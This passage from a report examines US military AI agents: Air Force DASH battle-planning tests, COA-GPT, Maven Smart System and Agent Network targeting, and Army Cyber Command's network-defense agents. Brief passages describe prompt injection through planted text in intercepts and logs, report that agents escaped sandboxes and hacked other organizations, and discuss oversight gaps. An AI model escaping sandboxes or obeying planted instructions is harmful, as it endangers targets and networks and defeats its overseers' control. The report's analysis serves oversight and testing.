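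### Tests of machine-made plans

The Air Force has published more test results than Scale has. In 2025 it ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies had about two weeks to build AI tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The experiments covered tactical problems lasting minutes or hours, so they are an imperfect guide to theater planning. For the first experiment, held in April, the Air Force reported a seven-fold increase in speed with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

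DASH-2, held in July, tested how crews choose a weapon system for each target. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers took part. Developers watched crews work without AI, built tools that ranked the available weapons, and refined the tools in 45-minute simulations. The final demonstrations compared the speed of crews with and without the tools, and the number and quality of their options, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. The published accounts do not give the number of battle managers or explain how judges decided that an option was valid.

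Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 options per problem. Battle managers had an average of three minutes for each problem and could not read every option, so the software's ranking largely determined which ones they considered.

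Quality improved far less than speed. The Air Force said the tools made errors at about the same rate as people. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and the service believed that one correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, about 90 of 300 options would be bad. Claude described the errors as subtle, such as failing to account for the right sensor in certain weather. Someone who does not know the sensor may not notice such an error. A participating captain said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the tools also produced inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message.

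TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted Claude's caution with the enthusiasm of the service's press release days earlier. The two views are compatible, because a tool can match people's error rate and still create more checking by producing many more options.

DASH-3, in September, came closer to operational planning. Seven teams, again six from industry and one from the Air Force, built tools that generated courses of action for tasks such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. The human planners came from the US, Canada and the UK. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, reported that the human planners took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were "viable and tactically valid." The tools took under a minute, and 97 percent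 of the best tool's options met that standard.

That gap probably overstates the advantage a tool would have in a real headquarters. The 97 percent is the best tool's score, while the 48 percent is typical human performance. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores or say how many people took part, how many options it judged, or who judged them. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers had chosen unfamiliar problems and deliberately put the planners under stress. Most planners knew air operations but not the other services' weapons, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which the software retained but people forgot under pressure. The company with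 the best score had also reformatted all the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative material so that its tool could use them.

In a real operation, someone would have to do that preparation while the data kept changing. Staff also added weather by hand, as announced closures or delays, so the experiment did little to test for the kind of mistake Claude had described two months after DASH-2. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (invented facts) in DASH-3, but a lieutenant who used the tools called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action was one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces could execute.

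The Air Force has since run at least one more sprint, in which a Space Force officer led the crew and government-owned software let competing companies' tools work together. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reported plans to move successful tools to classified networks but gave no figures for the quality of the tools' options.

COA-GPT's original test was easier to inspect but less like planning in a real headquarters. Goecks and Waytowich used a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river and defeat 17 enemy units. They compared COA-GPT with an expert human player and with AI trained by trial and error in the game, measuring the game score and each side's casualties. They reported that COA-GPT produced sound plans faster than the alternatives and adapted better to a commander's wishes.

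No panel of officers judged the plans, however, and the enemy was the game's ordinary computer opponent, which mostly defended fixed crossings. Friendly units followed their opening commands throughout, so the test did not show how well the system would replan after a surprise. The human feedback was a fixed script, which included instructions to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft and to have the scout take one bridge while two groups attacked the artillery. Any improvement after those instructions reflects the researchers' tactical advice as well as the model's ability to follow it.

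More than two years later, COA-GPT was still an experimental platform. Soldiers used it in July 2026 at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, where leaders could direct its agents by drawing on a shared map. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) promised planning in seconds instead of hours or days, but reported no test of whether the plans were better.

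These experiments leave most of the planning process untested. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) found little research on AI designs that follow military doctrine through the whole planning cycle. A tool that does well with clean, agreed data may do worse when given another agent's summary.

Scale's main evidence for faster planning is a test in which teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. *Media Monitor* attributes the result to "a leading defense research organization" but does not name it, and gives neither the number of planners nor the method of judging quality. The advertisement for Scale AI's eBook *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* applies the same figure to strategic and operational planning as a whole, though mission analysis is only one step. If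 that step took a quarter of the total time, finishing it 36 percent sooner would shorten planning by 9 percent. Still, cutting about a third of the time from one step is easier to believe than a 400-fold increase in speed, especially if the test counted the time people spent checking the agents' work.

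## Agent Network and the Maven Smart System

Thunderforge is for planning across a theater, while the Maven Smart System helps US forces find and strike individual targets. They used Maven throughout the war with Iran. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project to have agents search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. It named Palantir, which makes Maven, as one of the project's two suppliers.

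### From a detection to a strike

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who, Stanley told Congress, spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the wider Maven program, which includes the algorithms that recognize objects in images, from the Maven Smart System, the software that shows users the results.

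In 2024 the version of Maven at Central Command, which directs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Targeting data includes drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written documents. Many of the collection systems use their own formats, so analysts used to consult several terminals and sometimes compare printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Maven shows the data on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations.

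The Pentagon's public demonstrations show how a user gets from an image to a strike. Image-recognition software, which is not a language model, draws a yellow box around a possible target in live drone or satellite video. An analyst reviews the label. The user then selects the target, and Maven lists the aircraft and other weapons in the area, with the distance, fuel needs and time to strike for each. An algorithm can rank these options. The user chooses one, orders the strike on the same screen and watches the result through drones or other sensors.

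In the air planning cycle, staff have to move a finished plan into an older system before it becomes an order. Maven removes much of that transfer. Stanley said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, "where humans were literally moving detections left and right." Maven's users, at least those with permission to order strikes, therefore have operational access. An agent with its own account would have it too if it could use the same functions.

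The best-documented gain in efficiency comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise is easier than a war, but the difference in staff is about a hundredfold, so the estimate could be well off and the gain would still be large.

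Figures from the Iran war are larger and harder to interpret. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Planners had probably prepared many of those targets before the war, and a count of strikes does not show how many detections were wrong or how many strikes hit the wrong thing. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting from days to seconds, and that coordinating targets in Central Command's region had gone from weeks to hours. The second figure better reflects the whole process, which includes people consulting one another. A few seconds might be enough for one step, such as ranking the available aircraft.

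### Language models inside Maven

Maven had agents, or something close to them, before the Pentagon announced Agent Network. Palantir connects language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe three of the resulting tools. Maven Threads works with documents that users upload, Maven Logic lets users build functions around a language model without programming, and Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with "enterprise-specific information and tools." In a March 2026 blog post, Palantir described loading detections from drone sensors into an agent, which then recommended next steps.

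Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said a language model can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image-recognition software and help an analyst work out what an enemy intends. An anonymous official at the same agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. In CSIS's account, the official gave no method for either number.

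Until 2026 these tools used Anthropic's Claude, the first model from a leading AI company to run on classified networks. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it had no ready replacement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that adding other models to classified systems took a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, though CSIS could not establish which of them, if any, would run in Maven. Because a harness may not suit a new model, the department would need to test its agents again after a switch.

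### Who has access

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to James Mazol, Michael's deputy. Maven reportedly had over 20,000 users in May 2025, so the number doubled about every seven months between then and September 2026, slightly slower than the six months that Palantir claims. Mazol attributed the growth to the war, and said that the department was extending Maven to all the commands and the National Guard Bureau. Every combatant command already used it by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and NATO has its own version.

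The Marine Corps opened access much further on October 1. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes an order that lets all personnel in the covered commands, at any level, get accounts on the networks they have permission to use. The order also added the Marine reserve command to the covered units. A person familiar with the expansion said it would give the Corps "unfettered access" to the unclassified, Secret and Top Secret versions, but each Marine still needs the right clearance, so some may get only the unclassified version.

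The total number of users is a poor measure of how many people find or strike targets with Maven, because some use it to follow troop movements or supplies. Transportation Command's specialists built their cable summaries and flight reports in it. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reported Stanley's estimate that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing data. Stanley has also spoken of extending AI-enabled warfare to more than three million people across the department.

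In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* that the fiscal 2027 request includes more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven. The existing contract has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Maven is becoming the basis for the department's plan to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons across all the services, although GAO found in April 2025 that the department still had no framework to guide that plan or measure its progress. If the plan succeeds, an agent connected to Maven could reach many of these systems as well as a map of targets.

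### Agent Network

The department announced Agent Network on June 25, 2026. Stanley's office leads it with Southern Command, European Command and Pacific Command (the announcement's name for Indo-Pacific Command). Perez reported for the news site MeriTalk that it will begin with military decision-making and "predictive targeting". The department did not define "predictive targeting", which presumably means forecasting where a target will be or what it will do. The longer-term aim is to offer agents through one shared network so that units do not have to build their own.

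This is the opposite of the approach on GenAI.mil. A shared set of agents is easier to test, but a mistake in one could reach three headquarters on the same day.

The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that "continuously scan" intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds." The announcement includes no example, but an invented one shows what this could involve.

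Suppose a drone films a truck parked under trees. Image-recognition software labels it as a possible missile launcher and adds a record with the truck's coordinates and a confidence score. An agent that checks for new records then searches for related material and finds a radio intercept from the same valley two hours earlier and a week-old report of a missile unit moving nearby. The agent outputs a *finding* that a launcher is probably at this location, along with its reasons.

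To turn the finding into options, the agent queries the operational systems for information about friendly forces. Two jets can arrive in 20 minutes, a ship's missile would take 35, and a second drone could get there in 10 for a closer look. The agent presents these three choices with the likely advantages and risks of each. The commander reads them and decides to send the drone. If it confirms the launcher, the commander may then order a strike.

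Every earlier step affects the commander's decision. If the agent missed a report that a relief agency uses similar trucks, all three options will look better than they are. The enemy also has some influence over what the agent reads, since other people write the intercepted messages and social media posts and may plant instructions in them for an AI system. The promised few seconds cover only the agent's work, so a commander who wants an analyst to read the intercept will also have to wait for the analyst.

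The announcement called Agent Network "launched" but said testing and operational evaluation would take place during "development and fielding," so the project was still under development in June. It may have advanced since, but in November *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI* (Wheatley, 2026) reported no test results or use by a command.

### What Palantir and Lumbra supply

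Palantir supplies the command software the project builds on, which also underlies Maven. Lumbra, a startup, supplies the *orchestration* software, a harness for many agents at once. It assigns each part of a task to an agent or program, gives it the data it needs, passes its result to the next one, and keeps a record. In the example, one agent might search the intercepts while another checks aircraft and an ordinary program calculates flight times. The orchestration software would start each of them, collect the results, and give them to an agent that writes the options.

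Aaron Brown, a former CIA officer, and Michael Hiebert, a former special forces officer, founded Lumbra in 2025. Wheatley describes three parts of its platform, LumbraOS:

- Nebula runs the agents and traces each claim they make to the source behind it.
- StarChart links information from different datasets and carries tags for how sensitive each piece is.
- Astrolabe tests agents before they go into use, monitors them afterwards and enforces rules on what they may do.

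Lumbra's job notice for an *Applied AI Engineer, Core Platform* gives more detail about the first of these. The role involves combining "deterministic and non-deterministic tool use" in long chains of actions. A deterministic tool, such as a flight-time calculator, returns the same result every time for the same input. A language model summarizing an intercept may word the summary differently on each run, and may sometimes leave something out. If the chain uses deterministic tools wherever it can, fewer of its results depend on a model's judgment.

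A second notice, Lumbra's *Cleared Software Engineer, Integrations*, covers connections to restricted data sources and to the chat and collaboration programs analysts already use. It also requires Nebula to run on classified networks without an internet connection. An agent that can post in a unit's chat channel can change something outside its own interface, even if it only posts a question. The notices describe work Lumbra wanted new staff to do, so they do not establish which of these functions Agent Network has.

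The company is small for such a role. One of the notices lists 17 employees, though the company may have hired more since it raised $25 million in November. It has some relevant experience, because its agents were running on a top-secret network within six months of a contract with an unnamed intelligence agency. Lumbra's *Nebula*, a sales listing, advertises "human oversight on every agent action." That could mean that a person approves each action or can look at a log of them later, and the difference matters a great deal in targeting.

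### Between planning and the strike

In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) defined Agent Network as agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." The *kill chain* is the sequence of steps from noticing a target to checking whether a strike worked. According to the June announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets."

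The two descriptions can both be true, because agents can support every step without making the two decisions that the announcement reserves for people. But that limit depends on the word "autonomously", and it does not restrict agents in most of the chain, which US forces usually divide into six steps.

| Step | What happens | What the department has disclosed about the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Someone or something notices a possible target | They scan for it continuously |
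| Fix | Staff confirm what and where it is | Not public, including whether agents can redirect a drone |
| Track | Sensors follow it | Not public |
| Target | Staff match a weapon to it and check legal limits and the risk to civilians | They present options; a commander decides |
| Engage | A commander orders the strike and a unit carries it out | They do not strike autonomously; their role in sending an approved order is not public |
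| Assess | Staff check the result and may propose another strike | Not public |

Redirecting a drone harms nobody directly, but it takes the drone away from whatever it was watching. An agent could also reserve an aircraft, ask a unit to prepare a weapon or put a target on a list for review. None of these actions selects or strikes a target in the announcement's sense, but an agent that could take any of them would have operational access.

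An agent that filters detections for a commander also does part of the selecting. If the image-recognition software produces 2,000 detections overnight and the agent presents five, the commander selects from those five. The agent has in effect rejected the other 1,995, perhaps for good reasons, and the commander is unlikely to see them.

To judge the system, an outsider would need to know which tools the agents can call, whose account they use, what happens after a commander clicks "approve", and how often the findings are wrong. The department disclosed none of this in June. Some of it would help an enemy and should stay secret. The case for secrecy is weaker for whether an agent can task a sensor without approval, because the department could disclose that without naming the sensor.

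### Must some tasks defeat a language model?

Defense One reported the announcement alongside a mathematical argument from *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) that such agents will inevitably fail at some tasks. Co-author Vishal Sikka has some commercial interest in this conclusion because he works at Vianai Systems, which the paper cites among efforts to make language models more rigorous.

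A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and produces its reply one token at a time. To choose the next token, it compares every token in the text so far with every other. If there are N tokens, each represented by a list of d numbers, this takes roughly N² × d operations. This number does not depend on how hard the question is. Sikka and Sikka found that a small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an equation.

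Some tasks require more operations than a model performs. The model cannot have carried out such a task, so it can give a correct answer only by luck. Sikka and Sikka cite the time-hierarchy theorem, a 1965 proof that computers can solve some problems only if they have more time. They conclude that a model given a sufficiently complex task "will unavoidably hallucinate."

The argument also applies to agents that check other agents. Suppose one agent proposes a route through 20 cities and calls it the shortest. To confirm this by brute force, a second agent would have to compare it with about 10¹⁷ other routes. If the second agent has the same limit as the first, it cannot do the check either. This matters for any system in which one agent reviews targets proposed by another.

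The obvious objection is that the limit applies to each token, while an agent can generate thousands of tokens in one response, and the harness can then call the model again with everything it has produced so far. A computer's processor also does a small, fixed amount of work in each cycle, yet it can solve large problems. Sikka and Sikka anticipated part of this objection. They doubt that "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, escape the limit, because each token still gets the same computation and the number of tokens is far too small for many complex tasks. The first reason does not support their doubt, since many bounded steps can add up to a large computation. The second is sound, but developers can increase the number of tokens, so it is not a fixed limit of the model.

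An agent can also call other programs, which is a stronger objection to the argument. The route problem is hard only for someone who compares every route. The Held–Karp algorithm, from 1962, finds the shortest route through 20 cities in roughly 420 million operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. That is less than one two-hundredth of the operations the Llama model used on a 17-token prompt. The model used more than enough operations to run the algorithm, but it was not running it. An agent does not need to run the algorithm internally, but it does need to recognize the problem, pass the right distances to a program and report the result correctly.

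Sikka and Sikka largely concede this. They limit their claim to individual models, say that several models together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and suggest composite systems as a remedy. Agent Network is designed as a composite system. Sikka and Sikka's example also explicitly rules out shortcuts, but a military planner would use any available. For much larger problems, exact methods can become too slow on any computer, so people settle for a good answer, as the staff who schedule air missions already do.

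Proofs of this kind also show only that failures exist, not how often they occur. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) similarly argues that other impossibility proofs for language models need careful interpretation before anyone applies them in practice. Illia Pashkov, the editor who warned Defense One about unsupervised agents, offered practical evidence on the other side when he said he had watched agents "compress weeks of analyst work into an afternoon." That is one observer's experience, but it fits the view that much staff work is long and tedious without being complex in the mathematical sense.

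Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time. The true figure could be higher because real agents can notice and correct some errors, or lower because a wrong identification at the start can make every later step wrong. Programs can help with flight times and fuel, but they can't calculate whether a truck under trees is a launcher.

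Part of the argument about checking still holds. An analyst can open the intercept that an agent cites and see within a minute whether it supports the claim, so Lumbra's source tracing is useful. But to confirm that no other report contradicts the claim, the analyst would have to repeat the search across 179 sources or more.

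## Army Cyber Command's agents in cyber work roles

US Army Cyber Command operates and defends the Army's part of the Department of Defense Information Network (DODIN) and carries out cyber attacks. In August 2025 it was testing AI tools that advised its soldiers. A year later its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said agents were searching the network for intruders every day. This is the clearest public case of one command moving from assistants to agents, though nearly everything known about the agents comes from Eubank's remarks.

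### Assistants on Gabriel Nimbus

The command's main assistants draw on Gabriel Nimbus, a platform that gathers logs from computers across the Army's networks. Logs record events such as sign-ins, program launches and connections to outside addresses. AFCEA's *Big Data Enables Artificial Intelligence on Army Networks* reported that the Army had doubled the number of devices supplying logs in nearly real time. Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, who then led the command, compared investigating a network without enough sensors to walking into an empty room. She saw the platform as preparation for automation and eventually AI.

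More logs also gave analysts more to search. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an official news story from the command, describes two tools it had added by June 2026. GuardianGPT is a chat interface, and NimbusAI is a "workflow engine," software that runs a series of steps on the data. Analysts ask questions in ordinary language, and the tools turn network data into briefings for commanders. Garrett writes that a commander facing an intrusion needs to see the threat, its effect on operations and the options for a counterattack. The story includes no sample questions, but an analyst trying to meet those needs might ask which computers contacted a suspicious address in the past week and which units use them.

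Both tools are advisory by this description. Captain Ryan Brown, who leads platform integration in the command's data office, told Garrett that NimbusAI lets soldiers assess "an already-identified threat" instead of searching for one. Users may not notice what the tool leaves out, as with Transportation Command's cable summaries.

Other units tried assistants too. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) described GHOSTCREW, a tool for the soldiers on red teams, who attack the Army's own networks to find weaknesses. It predicts likely routes of attack and recommends what to do, and the red team makes the final decision. Hull's *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (2026) described a training exercise in which soldiers used Google's Gemini to organize data and speed up work on their defense plans, and checked everything it produced.

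### A task force of about ten people

In April 2026 the Army invited executives from 14 technology companies to a wargame set in 2027. In the scenario, the enemy used AI to launch repeated cyber attacks that adapted to the Army's defenses, arguably faster than people could respond, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Eubank told reporters that what he had expected in 12 to 18 months "has arrived today," according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

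The command set up Task Force Lexington the same month. Eubank made it public in August, in a speech and interview reported in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026). Members of the command had visited the West Coast for advice and concluded that a small group should work only on AI. The task force had about eight to ten civilians and service members, led by a lieutenant colonel. Other parts of the command bring it requests, ranging from help with situation reports to agents for red teams.

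Eubank argued that the command needs more workers and that building agents is the quickest way to get them. He said the command would not use agents to replace people. It planned to hold a "rigorous" training event the following month to teach its workforce what AI could and could not do for them, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026).

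### How the task force makes an agent

The task force bases each agent on a human job. The military divides cyber work into *work roles*, each with its own training standard, and the first agents took roles such as developer, data engineer, host analyst and exploitation analyst. A host analyst examines individual computers for signs of an intruder. An exploitation analyst looks for ways into a target's systems, so the roles are not purely defensive. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) covers ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army project for agents that hack adversaries.

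Starting from a work role gives the developers a description of the job and a test for it. It can also limit access, since a host analyst agent doesn't need an exploitation analyst's tools. The task force then builds the harness. Eubank has not listed the harness's tools, but a host analyst agent would need at least tools to query logs, inspect suspicious files and record its findings.

The agents then go through training, which Eubank said is "to the same standard that humans get trained." Each agent has a job qualification record, which lists the tasks to master when used for a human trainee. People take much longer than agents to qualify. A USAJOBS advertisement gives a new civilian employee nine months to meet the foundational requirements for a cyber work role and 12 months to meet the "resident" requirements, which concern on-the-job performance.

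A shared standard is useful, but passing is weaker evidence of an agent's skill than of a person's. Someone who finds a malicious program hidden among a computer's scheduled tasks will probably recognize a similar trick elsewhere, while a model may succeed because the exercise closely resembles its training data, then miss a variation. The command would need to test an agent on many versions of each task, which is easier with software than with a soldier.

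The agent then works in a sandbox, an environment separate from the live network, while people watch. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that agents had escaped their sandboxes and hacked other organizations, so this stage reduces the danger without removing it.

When an agent makes a mistake, Eubank said, people teach it the right way and it "retrains itself." This could mean that the task force trains the model further or adds a correction to the instructions and examples in the harness. A new instruction is easy to read and remove, but further training can alter how the model handles other tasks, so the task force would have to repeat tests the agent had already passed. An Army press release quoted in Southwest Ledger's *Army leaders discuss human-machine teams, artificial intelligence-enabled agents* (2026) says only that the Army evaluates the agents' performance and uses the results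 in later training.

Finally, the agent starts work on the Army's part of the DODIN. Human operators check what it does there and retrain it before the pair moves on to another task, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), DefenseScoop's report on a speech Eubank gave in October.

### Why the command avoided frontier models

Eubank said the command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable models that AI companies sell. He wanted to show that the command could do the work without the largest companies, though other firms still help. He also cited a lack of AI governance and the cost of tokens, the units companies usually charge by. Without governance, he said, "we're going to price ourselves out of business," so he seems to have meant rules on how much people use AI as well as rules on safety.

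Agents use many more tokens than chat assistants because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step. If a search takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens of log data, the model will process about 2.5 million tokens, although only 100,000 of them are new. Companies may discount repeated text, but a command that runs such searches all day on a large network could still run up a large bill.

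If the command ran its own models, it would not pay per token, but it would need the computers to run them. Eubank said there would never be enough computing power. The command has not disclosed which models its agents use, how large they are or where they run.

Smaller models can also be harder to control. Soldiers in another Army cyber unit found this when they built an AI system as a practice target for a training range, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an issue of the 780th Military Intelligence Brigade's magazine. Powerful processors connected to the top-secret range would have had to stay there permanently, so the soldiers chose a small open-source model that could run on ordinary ones. Such models often lost track of the conversation and didn't follow their instructions. The developer got the system to work by limiting it to two tools and adding a simple check before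 either could run. Agents with narrow work roles may benefit from the same approach, though the task force's models could be much better.

Other military organizations have chosen differently. US Cyber Command intends to use the strongest models it can get from any company or country, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). It is building systems that let it switch between them. Mitchell (2026) reported in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that the Army itself plans to use frontier models to test the security of vendors' software. Even within Army Cyber Command, the 179th team had used Gemini a few months earlier, so the policy may cover only the task force's agents.

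### Agents on the live network

According to Eubank, the task force created and trained its first agents in about 45 days. If he was counting from its creation in April, they were ready by the middle of June. That is faster than a person, who takes months to qualify, but the model already had general knowledge of computers and programming. Eubank also did not say how many tasks the first agents could do.

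By August, he said, the command had 17 "agentic mission elements." In a human Cyber Protection Team, a mission element is a group assigned to a particular mission. DefenseScoop reported that 17 "agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" were searching the DODIN every day, while AFCEA reported 17 agentic elements in addition to others from Cyber Protection Teams. Because the reports differ, the 17 may include some human groups. Neither outlet reported how many agents an element contains, so the total number of agents is unclear.

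In October, Eubank said the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts and analytic support officers. He said it had built and trained agents for these roles and run them in a sandbox, and that some had moved onto the Army's network over time. He did not say that a complete team of agents was working there. The task force was also sharing its tools with other organizations, including the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command, which defends the wider DODIN.

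Eubank claimed that an agent could do in two days what took an analytic support officer six months. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports the claim but does not describe the task. *Analytic Support Officers* (Szewczyk and Ehrnstein, 2025) describes the job, which is among the most skilled in the cyber force. These officers search very large collections of network traffic and computer logs for faint signs of an intrusion. They form a hypothesis about what an intruder might have done, write programs and statistical models to test it, and automate the detection of whatever they find.

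An agent could save a lot of time on such work because it can write a program, run it, read the result and try again without a break. Six months is about 125 working days, so the claim implies a speed-up of more than 60 times. The actual gain would be smaller if the claim left out the time people spent checking the results. Adding two working weeks for checking would bring the total to 12 days, about ten times faster than before. But a tenfold gain on one well-defined analysis would not mean that the agent could do the officer's whole job.

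All of these figures come from a commander's statements, and the command has published no data to support them. The news reports cover the same few speeches and interviews, so they do not confirm one another. Eubank's repeated public descriptions of the program are good evidence that it exists and is growing, but weak evidence of how well the agents work.

It is also unclear whether the agents are advisory, able only to read logs and inspect computers, or have operational access that lets them stop a program, block an address or disconnect a computer. Eubank spoke of agents helping to "operate, secure, defend, and attack the network," which suggests he wants them to do more than read, but he has not described a case in which one altered a live system.

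### Who decides what an agent may do alone

People at the command watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do without supervision. Ceder's account suggests that the board considers each agent and task separately. The command has not published the board's members, criteria or decisions. In October, Eubank said that all work was still "human-in-the-loop," so the board had apparently not yet allowed any agent to work unsupervised.

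He seems to use that phrase loosely. Strictly, it means that a human approves an action before the agent takes it. Ceder reported that the agent teams checked in with human teams daily, and in August Eubank described agents on a mission "with a human watching." An agent searching logs may run thousands of queries in a day, too many for anyone to usefully approve each one. People may approve the important actions and watch the rest. That would fit Eubank's statement, reported by AFCEA, that humans are "in and on the loop."

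The command plans to loosen these controls gradually. Eubank said it bases its guardrails, the limits on what agents may do, on what people have learned from years of running, defending and attacking networks. As agents learn, he said, "we open the framework up." He compared the agents to human operators who know only the basics and so may do only a little. If people had to approve every defensive action indefinitely, an automated attack could spread while the agent waited for approval.

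The comparison with new employees is weaker for rare mistakes. If an agent completes 1,000 supervised tasks without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 0.3 percent, by a standard statistical rule. At that rate, a person who does ten tasks a day makes one serious mistake about every 33 days, while an agent that does 10,000 tasks a day makes 30 a day. The 0.3 percent figure assumes that the model stays the same and that later tasks resemble the earlier ones, and an intruder will try to make them different.

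Lessons from human operators may also not cover dangers specific to agents, such as prompt injection. An intruder can choose a file's name or the text of a web request, and either may appear in the logs an agent reads.

A growing threat could also loosen the guardrails, and much faster. After the April wargame, Eubank told his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum" that would allow agents more freedom as the threat grew. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told reporters that the Army might accept a different level of risk during a conflict than in peacetime. Accepting more risk may be justified when the Army could lose its network by waiting. But agents do not become more reliable when a war starts. If the command expects to give them more freedom then, it needs to test them with that freedom beforehand, so that it does not first learn during an attack how they behave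 without supervision.

### What would confirm the assurances

In August, Eubank said that humans were responsible for all risk and that the command had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf." In October, he said that none of its agents had "strayed."

The first statement is plausible if it is about who has authority. For example, disconnecting a server might stop an intruder but also interrupt a unit's supply orders, and the command can require a person to make that choice. But agents affect risk even when they only search. If an agent reports that a group of computers is clean, a commander may send human analysts elsewhere. The commander remains responsible for that decision but has relied on the agent's judgment.

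In the second assurance, straying could mean reaching a system outside an agent's assignment, or merely trying to. If an agent requests a forbidden tool 50 times and the harness refuses each time, the agent has not strayed in the first sense, but the task force should want to know why it kept requesting the tool. A record of every request, including rejected ones, would settle the matter if someone outside the command could examine it, as would a list of what each agent's account allows it to change.

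The absence of any reported incident does not show that the agents can find intruders. Barrett said that confirming an adversary is not in the network is at least as valuable as finding one, but an agent that finds nothing may have missed an intruder. Outside testers could check for this by planting harmless imitations of an attack without telling the task force, then giving human teams the same search. Some of the planted files could contain instructions meant to mislead an agent.

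The testers would have to count false alarms as well as missed attacks. FedTech reported that the prototype of Panoptic Junction, the command's AI system for continuous monitoring, had an 87 percent success rate at detecting malicious activity. At that rate, if a network produced a million events a day and 100 were malicious, the system would catch 87 of them. But if it also raised an alarm for just 1 percent of the harmless events, analysts would have about 10,000 false alarms a day to sort through.

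The Defense Cyber Defense Command could run such tests, since it already receives the task force's tools and helps protect the network. The results could stay classified, with only the overall rates made public. The Army has already asked industry for some of the necessary records. For Project Griffin, a separate network-defense effort, it required a "complete and automated audit trail" of every action, DefenseScoop reported. The Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the project, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026).

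## Project Griffin and automated network defense

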